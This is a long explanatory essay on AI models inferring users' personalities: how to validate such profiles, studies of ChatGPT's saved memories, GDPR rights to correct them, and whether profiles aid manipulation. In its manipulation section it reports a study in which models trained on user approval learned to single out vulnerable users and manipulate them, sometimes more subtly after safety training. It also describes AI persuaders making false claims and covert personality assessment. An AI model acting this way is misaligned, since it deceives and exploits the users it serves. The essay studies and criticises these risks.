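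For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, it must be 2.8 times its standard error. When both correlations come from the same people, the standard error is about √(2(1 − *c*)/(*N* − 3)). Here *c* is how far chance pushes the two correlations in the same direction, and a formula published by James Steiger in 1980 puts it at about .22 if the model and the friend correlate at .25. Solving for *N* gives

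*N* = 3 + 2 × (1 − .22) × (2.8 / .107)² ≈ 1,070

Detecting a difference of .05 between a model and human judges would take about 4,000 people. A study of 100 people could reliably detect only a difference of around .35, so most claims from samples of that size that a model beats human judges are premature.

The researcher also has to recruit far more people than the calculation requires. Of the 73,266 Estonian speakers who completed the survey by Mõttus and colleagues, only 29% had usable ratings from an informant. At that rate, 1,070 complete cases would require about 3,700 volunteers. People with informants were also somewhat more open and more satisfied with life than those without.

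### A protocol

A study of Ruth's assistant could go as follows.

1. Fix the predictions in advance. The researcher settles on one version of the model, one set of instructions and one way of calculating reliability, removes messages that state the answers, and publishes the predictions before looking at any criterion. One might be that the conscientiousness score will correlate at .20 or more with punctuality, and more strongly than the anxiety score does. The second half of that prediction guards against a general good impression passing for a trait.

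2. Recruit three informants per person from whom the model has no text. If Ruth has pasted Paul's emails into her chats, the model may have picked up Paul's opinion of her, and his agreement would then be worth little. At least one informant should know her from work and one from elsewhere. Neither they nor Ruth should see the profile until they have finished their ratings.

3. Choose the criterion by the type of trait. For anxiety, Ruth could report her mood on her phone several times a day. For conscientiousness, the researcher could combine deadline records with the informants' average. A need for approval calls for an experiment like the one with the coin. Each person should also complete an ordinary questionnaire, so that the researcher can check whether the model adds to it.

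4. Compare the model with a baseline that knows only age and sex. Revelle gives a good example of why baselines matter. A test that screened military recruits for future psychiatric illness was right 76% of the time, but calling everyone healthy would have been right about 80% of the time. The test still identified 55% of those who became ill, which the baseline could not do at all. The researcher should therefore report correlations or errors of each kind, as well as the percentage correct.

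5. Report the results by group. A model might read the short, blunt sentences of someone writing in a second language as coldness, and the average over everyone would hide it. For each group, the researcher should give both the correlation with the criterion and how far the model's scores run too high or too low. If second-language writers are a tenth of 1,070 people, their correlation will have a margin of error of about .19 either way, so the study should recruit extra people from any group it wants to say something about.

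## What deployed assistants infer about their users

Ruth asked for her profile, but an assistant can keep notes about her without being asked. Since 2024, ChatGPT has had a memory that stores short statements about the user and carries them from one chat to the next. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about real people.

### The notes ChatGPT kept

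The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their chat histories this way and donated them to research. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes the larger collection these donations belong to, which contains 138,000 conversations from 300 people.

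The exported files show each memory that ChatGPT saved and the message that triggered it. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users. They searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found that users had requested only 84 of the memories (4%). They conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked.

The search words they list are English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests, though probably not many. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) also searched in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. They found no request behind 95% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so the feature was working as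 described.

Dash and colleagues also report psychological content in 52% of the entries. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the entries, and its labels matched the researchers' own 93% of the time on a sample. The psychological category includes emotions, desires, intentions, beliefs and even what a person knows. Desires, which include simple preferences, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, so a wish for vegetarian recipes would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another recorded that the user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. The study doesn't count how many entries ascribed a lasting trait to someone, so the 52% figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT judges character.

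About 35% of users had health information in their saved ChatGPT memories, although OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive details unless asked. Zaman and Hoque give examples of memories that recorded a passing symptom as a lasting one, such as a "persistent" cough. If Ruth mentioned one sleepless night, an assistant could similarly record it as an ongoing sleep problem.

### Whether the notes matched the chats

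According to the paper's summary, 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users had said. That figure comes from matching words, and appears to be the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the conversation or in earlier memories. This is a weak test because a false entry can reuse the user's words. If Ruth wrote "my manager is anxious about the budget", the false entry "Ruth is anxious about the budget" would match on every word except her name. Counting earlier memories also means that a mistaken entry can count as support for a later one. The figure was 47% when entries were compared only with the message that triggered them.

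Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the same material, which is a better test.

| GPT-4o's verdict | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows total about 185 entries, or roughly three per user with memories. For instance, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, the assistant saved a memory that they like Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some entries that looked like errors were probably correct, because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given.

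Most of the entries are notes of what people said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such memories from inferences, which are conclusions that go beyond anything the user stated. "Ruth rewrites her emails to her manager" is a memory, and "Ruth is driven by a need for approval" is an inference. An assistant could have the memory right and still be wrong about the inference.

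Models are much less careful when a task calls for details that aren't in their notes. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims lacked adequate support in the three facts. The tasks partly caused this, since nobody can describe an apartment from someone's job and hobbies without inventing details. Ruth's request for a description of her personality has the same problem, although her assistant had three months of messages to work with.

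Asking a model how much it guessed is a poor way to choose between models. The models that reported the least guesswork tended to guess the most, although this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues also had the models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. The five models that added inferences fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier ones. The models were instructed to preserve what was already in memory, so the pilot is weak evidence about commercial products, but it shows how a bad guess could survive for months.

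### Changes since the study

ChatGPT already used more than its list of saved memories. Willison's *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that let ChatGPT draw on all past chats for paid accounts. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reprints a prompt that made ChatGPT reveal the resulting summary, which had headings such as "Helpful User Insights". Dash and colleagues counted only individually saved entries, so they would have missed this summary. It seems likelier than single entries to contain broad conclusions about a person, because it draws on many chats.

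In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing the old list with a system that writes and revises ChatGPT's memory in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. None of them checks whether a conclusion about the user's character is true. Updating memories as time passes can also introduce errors. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which would be false for anyone who cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT.

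Memory can now also use files and connected email. If Ruth's manager calls her needy in an email, his opinion might end up in her profile. The published studies of stored memories describe the older system, and Zaman and Hoque's data end in February 2026.

### What ordinary conversation reveals

People mostly ask assistants for help, and requests for help reveal little about personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot, and GPT-4 then scored their Big Five traits from the transcripts. The average correlation between its scores and a 60-item questionnaire was .117 when the chatbot was told to be a helpful assistant, .218 when it was told to get to know the user, and .443 when it was told to assess the user's traits without revealing that it was doing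 so. At .117, GPT-4 would put two people in the same order as their questionnaires about 54% of the time, and at .443 about 65%.

Half the participants could use the chatbot however they liked, which is closest to everyday use. Their results by trait were as follows.

| Trait | Helpful assistant | Getting to know the user | Covert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .02 | .32 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .06 | .07 | .38 |
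| Extraversion | .09 | .11 | .50 |
| Agreeableness | .18 | .18 | .25 |
| Neuroticism | .19 | .27 | .64 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about .2 or less, so the order of the traits within a column is unreliable. The difference between the first and last columns is much clearer. A few lines of hidden instructions made the chatbot far better at matching people's questionnaires, and people found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the friendly conversation. An assistant's maker could therefore have it ask different questions and learn much more than ordinary use reveals.

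Fifteen messages are few compared with Ruth's three months. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to sort users into three levels of each trait. It beat chance in several cases, most clearly for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where its accuracy was 44% above the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, the model was right 48% of the time.

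*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a news report on the study, gives a top accuracy of 61%, with better results for longer histories and weak ones for conscientiousness. The 61% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a program would be if it put everyone in the largest category. A current model might do better than RoBERTa with the same chats, but it would still be limited to what people happened to reveal.

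Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences about people from their ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to rate 215 inferences about themselves. The users called 77% accurate, which is weak evidence given the Barnum effect. The mistakes they caught are more informative because they are so specific. One user had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about that user. It also took another user's single request as a habit.

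These studies check inferences about a user's character only against what the user says. The memory study checks whether entries match the chat, and the trait studies use questionnaires. If Ruth jokes that she is hopeless with deadlines, the memory study would count "Ruth struggles with deadlines" as directly stated, even if she has never missed a deadline. A researcher could instead ask donors' friends to rate the same claims, or compare claims about punctuality with work records.

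### Correcting the record

Ruth may want to dispute "driven by a need for approval" before such a study is done. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can type corrections into a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, without proving anything. But the summary may leave things out, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. Ruth would have to delete the saved memory and the chats, files and emails behind it, or ChatGPT might draw the same conclusion again.

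Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted to correct inferences, while others wanted to restrict who could use them. An advantage of restriction is that nobody has to decide whether an inference is true. Participants considered 22 of the 215 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 accurate but uncomfortable. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI company using an inference, 2.58 with advertisers and 2.34 with outside services that act on the user's behalf.

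If Ruth lives in the European Union, the GDPR gives her rights of both kinds. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. In Dash and colleagues' labelling, only 28% of memories contained personal data, but nearly everything a company stores about an identifiable user is probably personal data in law.

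Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, given the purpose for which a company uses them. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and add a statement to incomplete data. It is hard to say when an inference is inaccurate. In *Nowak*, the court reasoned that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because the exam exists to record what the candidate knew. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they did not reflect the examiner's actual evaluation. A company could argue, by analogy, that Ruth's profile accurately records what its model concluded. She could reply that the company uses the profile to tailor advice to her, and so treats it as a description of her.

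Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling, people can challenge a profile as well as the data behind it. In one example, a surgery's computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The regulators don't consider this necessarily inaccurate if the patient never gets the disease, though the patient may still add a statement. By the same logic, "Ruth writes like people who score high on anxiety" could be true even if Ruth is perfectly calm, so a company's profiles would be harder to correct if it worded them as probabilities rather than as claims like "Ruth is anxious."

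In *Deldits* (2025), the court also considered how much proof a person must give. A refugee had asked the Hungarian authorities to correct the gender in their asylum register. The court held that the authorities could ask for reasonably sufficient evidence, but could not demand proof of surgery. Ruth therefore can't assume that her word will be enough. She could offer ratings from friends, or a record of how many drafts she writes when nobody will read the result. While the company checks, Article 18 lets her demand that it restrict its use of the disputed data.

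Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even someone who has consented can ask for human review and contest the decision. A chatbot's choice of a soothing tone is very unlikely to qualify as such a decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself qualify if a lender relies heavily on it. A personality score might be treated the same way if an employer relies heavily on it.

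Ruth may be able to stop the profiling without showing that the profile is wrong. If the company relies on "legitimate interests" to build it, she can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw that consent.

### How much a denial should count

A denial can be evidence without being proof. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ruth needs approval, and that 60% of people with this need would deny it, as would 90% of people without it. Her denial then lowers the chance to 40%. It would raise the chance only if people with the need were more likely to deny it than people without it. Anyone who treats her denial as a symptom is assuming this and should have evidence for it. Otherwise, they are counting both agreement and denial as support for the profile,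 so nothing Ruth says can count against it.

Some philosophers think that how we treat people's self-reports matters for reasons beyond accuracy. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that people often speak with authority about their own minds because they are making up their minds, rather than observing them. When Ruth says that she doesn't care what her manager thinks, she may partly be deciding not to. An assistant that treats her statement only as evidence treats her as an object of study, even if its prediction is right. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes another wrong, in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little weight. A model that gave less weight to women's denials of anxiety than to men's would reproduce that wrong on a large scale.

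These arguments work better for what Ruth intends or values than for how she compares with other people. Whether she worries more than most of her colleagues isn't up to her, and she can't directly observe how much they worry. If her word always prevailed, a profile could never correct her mistakes about herself. Deference could also be unkind. If someone wrote "I'm lazy and useless" during a bad month, the profile would record it as fact, whereas a friend would have disagreed.

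A company can let Ruth decide how it uses a claim about her without accepting that she is right about it. With an email assistant, this carries little risk. If the assistant wrongly stops treating her as someone who needs approval, she gets slightly less suitable advice, and she chose that risk herself. The company could record that Ruth disputes the claim, rather than record her denial as fact. A researcher testing the profile's accuracy should keep the original claim, because letting people edit their profiles before the test would turn the profiles into self-reports and make them look more accurate.

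The hard cases are those where a mistake would harm someone else. An employer hiring a crane driver can't rely solely on an applicant's claim that he is careful, since he may be wrong, or solely on a model's inference about him. The employer would learn more from a supervised trial on the crane than from the applicant's chat history.

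## Whether an accurate profile makes a person easier to manipulate

Someone who learns from an accurate profile what Ruth worries about could use it to sell her things she doesn't need. This risk is different from that of a wrong profile, which can make her miss out on good advice or even a job.

Not every such attempt is manipulation. Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Manipulation can also bypass it without deception. Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant also sells a proofreading service. It could tell her that the service catches wrong dates and offer a free trial. Or it could have the assistant mention, the night before her appraisal, that managers remember careless emails. The second message may be true, but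 it works by frightening her when she is least able to think it over.

A rough test for manipulation is whether a message would still work if Ruth knew how and why the company had chosen it. Few experiments apply this test. Most measure how much people's opinions or spending change, so they show what a profile adds to influence in general, not just to manipulation. A profile could help someone tailor a message to Ruth, choose her as a target, or win her trust.

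### Fitting the message to the person

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best results for tailoring messages to personality. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for opposite ends of a trait, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extravert's ad. In a repeat with 471 people, this fell to 0.29. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects in both studies, but agreeableness had none.

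In the repeat, Matz and colleagues told some participants that GPT-3 had tailored the ads to different personalities, but this made no significant difference to their preferences. By the rough test above, a phone ad that suits an extravert looks more like persuasion than manipulation.

Another of their studies involved 297 people who had filled in a personality questionnaire months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome that suited their most distinctive trait. Those who saw this ad first said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic ad. For a pair of sneakers, the difference was $5 and could easily have been chance. Participants only stated these amounts and did not have to pay them. In a further, preregistered study, 320 people saw only one version of each message. They rated matching messages as more effective but did not offer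 significantly more money.

The effect is smaller for political ads. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had people in Britain rate ten ads for persuasiveness and complete a questionnaire on openness. With real Facebook ads, each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between ad and reader lowered the rating by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. With ads that ChatGPT had rewritten for more or less open readers, the drop was about 0.03 points. They estimate that tailoring could bring another 2,490 of every 100,000 readers past the midpoint of the scale. Those readers would call the ad persuasive, but perhaps few of them would vote differently.

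In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured 900 participants' opinions before and after a debate of about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without them.

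That result combines the effect of the facts with the effect of arguing with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant advantage for GPT-4 with the facts, but they had made a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), the odds are 49% higher with the facts, but the plausible range runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from the facts or with none. Human debaters who had the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

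In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote short messages about four political issues while participants waited. Some messages were tailored to the reader's own demographic and political details, some were tailored to incorrect details, and some were generic. On average, generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The overall gap between generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but on sanctions against China the generic message was clearly better (11.94 points versus 7.29). Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader did not make its messages more persuasive.

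The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. To personalise the conversation, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In other versions, they also used nine demographic and political facts about the participant to train the model or select its replies. No method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one percentage point, and other changes increased it much more.

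| Change | Points added to the shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking each reply with a program that predicts opinion change (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

### Why the experiments disagree

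The studies that favour tailoring mostly measured how persuasive people found a message, while the studies that found little benefit measured whether people changed their minds. This difference could explain the conflicting results, because people may like an ad tailored to them without buying anything. The registered study by Matz and colleagues fits this explanation, since matching improved the ratings but had no clear effect on the outcome involving money.

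The iPhone studies compared a matching ad with one written for the opposite personality, so a preference for the matching ad could mean that it was especially good or that the other was off-putting. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations in most of their studies. Mismatches do seem to make messages less persuasive. The wrongly tailored political messages were only half as persuasive as the generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Wrongly personalised messages did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised messages did better in only one.

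A third possible reason is the kind of profile used. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits, so they should have expected to find nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, call this puzzling, because age, race and party strongly shape political views and are what campaigns have. Both sides have a point, since knowing Ruth's party reveals a lot about what she believes but little about whether she would respond better to reassurance or to a challenge. The dispute would be easier to settle with a large study that tailored messages to psychological traits, compared them with a good generic message and measured changes of opinion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive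 than a generic one.

Matz, Salvi, Simchon, Hackenburg and their colleagues all used what participants had reported about themselves, so the disagreement isn't explained by some profiles being inferred and others not. A profile inferred from someone's chats would also contain the model's mistakes, so these experiments probably overstate what such a profile could do.

However, people may respond to ads that fit their image of themselves, even where that image is wrong. If Ruth thinks of herself as spontaneous, an ad for spontaneous people might appeal to her, although Paul knows she plans every weekend a month ahead. An advertiser would then do better with a profile that matched her questionnaire answers than with one Paul had corrected. Whether a profile matches her self-reports and whether it is true could therefore have different effects on how easy she is to influence.

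### What extra accuracy is worth

Suppose that a message for extraverts gains 2 points of effect for each standard deviation that the reader is above average on extraversion, and that a message for introverts loses 2 points. Both work equally well on the average reader. A sender who knew everyone's true extraversion could give each person the better message. People are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so the sender would gain 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points over sending everyone the same message. With a profile that correlates at *r* with true extraversion, the gain shrinks to

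0.8 × 2 × *r*

| Correlation between profile and trait | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| .12 | 0.2 |
| .30 | 0.5 |
| .44 | 0.7 |
| .60 | 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.6 |

GPT-4's scores matched questionnaires with an accuracy of roughly .12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant and .44 when it covertly assessed the user. Doubling the accuracy from .30 to .60 gains only half a point.

Real effects may be smaller than 2 points. Matz and colleagues also asked people how much of $100 they would donate to politicians who argued for climate action in different moral terms. For each standard deviation that people were more liberal, the gap between their donations for the liberal-sounding and conservative-sounding speeches grew by $2, or $1 per message. Choosing speeches with perfect knowledge of everyone's ideology would therefore raise donations by about 80 cents per person, and using a profile that correlates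 .30 with ideology would raise them by 24 cents.

The calculation also assumes that the two messages are equally good on average, which favours tailoring. If the extraverts' message were 5 points better for the average reader, the introverts' message would be better only for people more than 1.25 standard deviations below average on extraversion, or about one in nine. With a profile that had a correlation of .30, the sender could almost never identify these people confidently enough to justify switching, and would do best to send everyone the extraverts' message. This may partly explain why a good generic message is so hard to beat.

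### Choosing whom to target

A profile may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users (2%) would fall for a fake investment. A profile that flags half of them, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, would flag 100 vulnerable people and 490 others. About 17% of the people flagged would be vulnerable, compared with 2% of all users.

Five out of six flags are therefore mistakes. The list would still help a swindler, because the flagged group contains vulnerable people at more than eight times the usual rate, and emailing the wrong person costs almost nothing. It is less useful to a swindler who can cheaply email all 10,000 people, since it leaves out half of the vulnerable people. It becomes valuable when each attempt takes a long conversation or risks a report to the police.

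A personality profile would probably detect fewer than half of the vulnerable people. If they are the top 2% on some trait, the profile would have to correlate with that trait at about .65 to detect half. At a correlation of .30, it would find only about 35 of the 200 vulnerable people, and about 7% of the people it flagged would be vulnerable.

Matz and colleagues note that agreeable people tend to be more open to persuasion of any kind, so agreeableness would be the natural trait for a manipulator to look for. But GPT-4 seemed to infer agreeableness least well when it covertly assessed users. Age is far easier to find out, and in Hackenburg and Margetts's study, tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people.

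Measuring lasting traits may also miss the passing moods that a manipulator could exploit. Simchon and colleagues recall a 2017 report that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt "worthless", although it apparently never offered this to advertisers. Researchers average a person's messages over many weeks to remove the effect of a bad night, but a manipulator may want to know about that night. An assistant that Ruth consults at two in the morning could notice that she is having a bad night without a long-term profile of her.

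A model can learn this kind of targeting without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on users' thumbs-up ratings. Some of the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, such as encouragement to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. Extra safety training and a second model that screened the training data helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler.

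The users were simulated, and real people may give less obvious clues about their weaknesses. But the experiment shows that a model can find susceptible people without a psychologist's list of traits, as long as some feature of their messages correlates with the reward.

### Winning trust

Ruth might also trust an assistant more if it resembled her. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) had 100 people fill in a Big Five questionnaire and then chat with two versions of GPT-4.1. One imitated the participant's personality and the other its exact opposite. Participants then rated how similar and how close they felt to each version, and whether they would chat with it again. Although they knew both were AI, 64% felt closer to the version that imitated them, and the average difference was a little over half a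 standard deviation.

The opposite personality is a poor comparison because most people describe themselves as fairly kind and calm, so their opposites are unkind and anxious, and few people enjoy talking to someone like that. The mirroring version wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and agreeable people preferred it most strongly. Participants may therefore have preferred the more pleasant partner, whether or not it resembled them. A fairer test would have each participant chat with a version that imitated a different participant. If they liked it just as much, matching their own profile would have made no difference.

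Two earlier experiments in the same paper are a little more convincing on this point. In one, 89 people chatted with an anxious and a calm version of GPT-4. They generally preferred the calm one, but the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious one (a correlation of .30). A general liking for pleasant company can't explain that correlation. In the other experiment, extraverts felt closer than introverts did to a version that imitated an extravert.

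Castiello and colleagues measured liking but did not test whether people would follow the model's advice, and one can change without the other. In the charitable-giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated. These were also short encounters with an unfamiliar chatbot. Ruth has used her assistant for three months, and nobody seems to have tested whether mirroring matters more in a relationship of that length.

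### Persuasion that needs no profile

AI can already be very persuasive without knowing much about its audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models, which mainly persuaded by supplying information, moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

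The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limit lowered its effect by 4.2 points, about ten times the average gain from personalisation in the 2025 study.

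The AI did read what people wrote and could respond to their objections. But Ruth's objections would reveal only her view of one policy, which she would share with anyone who argued with her about it.

These results bear on manipulation as well as persuasion, because many of the AI's claims were false. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were wrong (.05). A persuader willing to make things up can deceive people without knowing anything about their personality.

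When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A lasting change of opinion might therefore take repeated conversations, which an assistant is well placed to have.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave 3,160 people either an ordinary chatbot or one that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

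This is reassuring about politics, since people can leave a chatbot that lectures them, but less so about other subjects. Economic policy may not come up often when people use an assistant, whereas Ruth asks hers about emails nearly every day, so a hidden preference for one proofreading service would have many more chances to influence her. The experiment also used people's existing opinions to decide what to argue, without trying to exploit their fears.

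*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI's persuasive powers at work in the real world, even though any campaign could use them. That is a fair challenge to predictions of imminent mass manipulation, but it is weaker evidence about covert manipulation of individuals, because someone who has been manipulated has little reason to report it.

### Learning by trial

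A manipulator doesn't need to know why long, apologetic emails predict that somebody will pay for reassurance, only that they do.

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a program to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the program chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. The method required no theory of personality. Adding personal data increased the effect by less than one further point, so most of what the program had learned applied to people in general.

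A company could also run trials on one person. Suppose Ruth's assistant offers her the proofreading service 40 times over a few months, 20 times with a remark about her manager's opinion and 20 times with a remark about saving time, and that she would accept 30% of the first kind of offer and 10% of the second. The remark about her manager's opinion would come out ahead in about 95% of such trials, and the company could use it from then on. The difference would meet the usual standard of statistical significance for publication in only about a third of them, but the company can act on weaker evidence because it loses little if it picks the wrong remark.

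The trial is almost the same as the coin experiment that would test Ruth's need for approval. Both vary what she stands to gain and record what she does. Behavioural checks make a profile more trustworthy, but they also record which situations change her behaviour. A manipulator would want that record, and would find a questionnaire score much less useful. If Ruth agrees to such an experiment, the results should stay with her and the researcher, and whoever decides what her assistant recommends should not have access to them.

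Keeping profiles inaccurate would therefore be a poor defence against manipulation. A company that can test thousands of messages on its users can manipulate Ruth without knowing that she is anxious, and a wrong profile would still expose her to bad advice.

### Profiles that protect

An accurate profile can protect the person it describes. If an assistant has correctly inferred that Ruth hates to disappoint her manager, it could warn her when an email in his name demands that she buy gift cards within the hour. A gambling site that detects when someone is in trouble could stop sending them bonus offers. Treating everyone alike may give the most vulnerable people too little protection.

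Simchon and colleagues suggest a tool that compares ads with the user's personality and warns the user when the match is suspiciously close. They also cite evidence that people get better at spotting targeted ads after learning about their own personality. Both ideas depend on a reasonably accurate profile. If Ruth's profile wrongly called her an extravert, the tool would warn her about the wrong ads.

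The earlier figures for targeting apply to protection too. Flagging 590 people to reach 100 vulnerable ones is acceptable if the help is light, such as a question from the bank before a large payment. Freezing all 590 accounts would be much harder to defend, since 490 of the owners were in no danger. A swindler can tolerate a far less accurate profile than a bank can, because false alarms don't harm the swindler.

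Whether the profile protects or harms Ruth depends mostly on the goal of the system that uses it. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiment could recognise vulnerable users, as a protective assistant must, but their training rewarded users' approval rather than their welfare. The protective case is therefore strongest when Ruth controls the profile and the company earns nothing from her mistakes. So far, that case rests mainly on plausible examples rather than evidence that such profiles reduce harm in practice.

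### What the rules prohibit

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A need for approval isn't among the listed vulnerabilities, so Ruth would have to rely on the first ban, but a proofreading subscription she didn't need would hardly count as significant harm.

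AI developers also have their own rules against manipulation. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or run political campaigns. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs them to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

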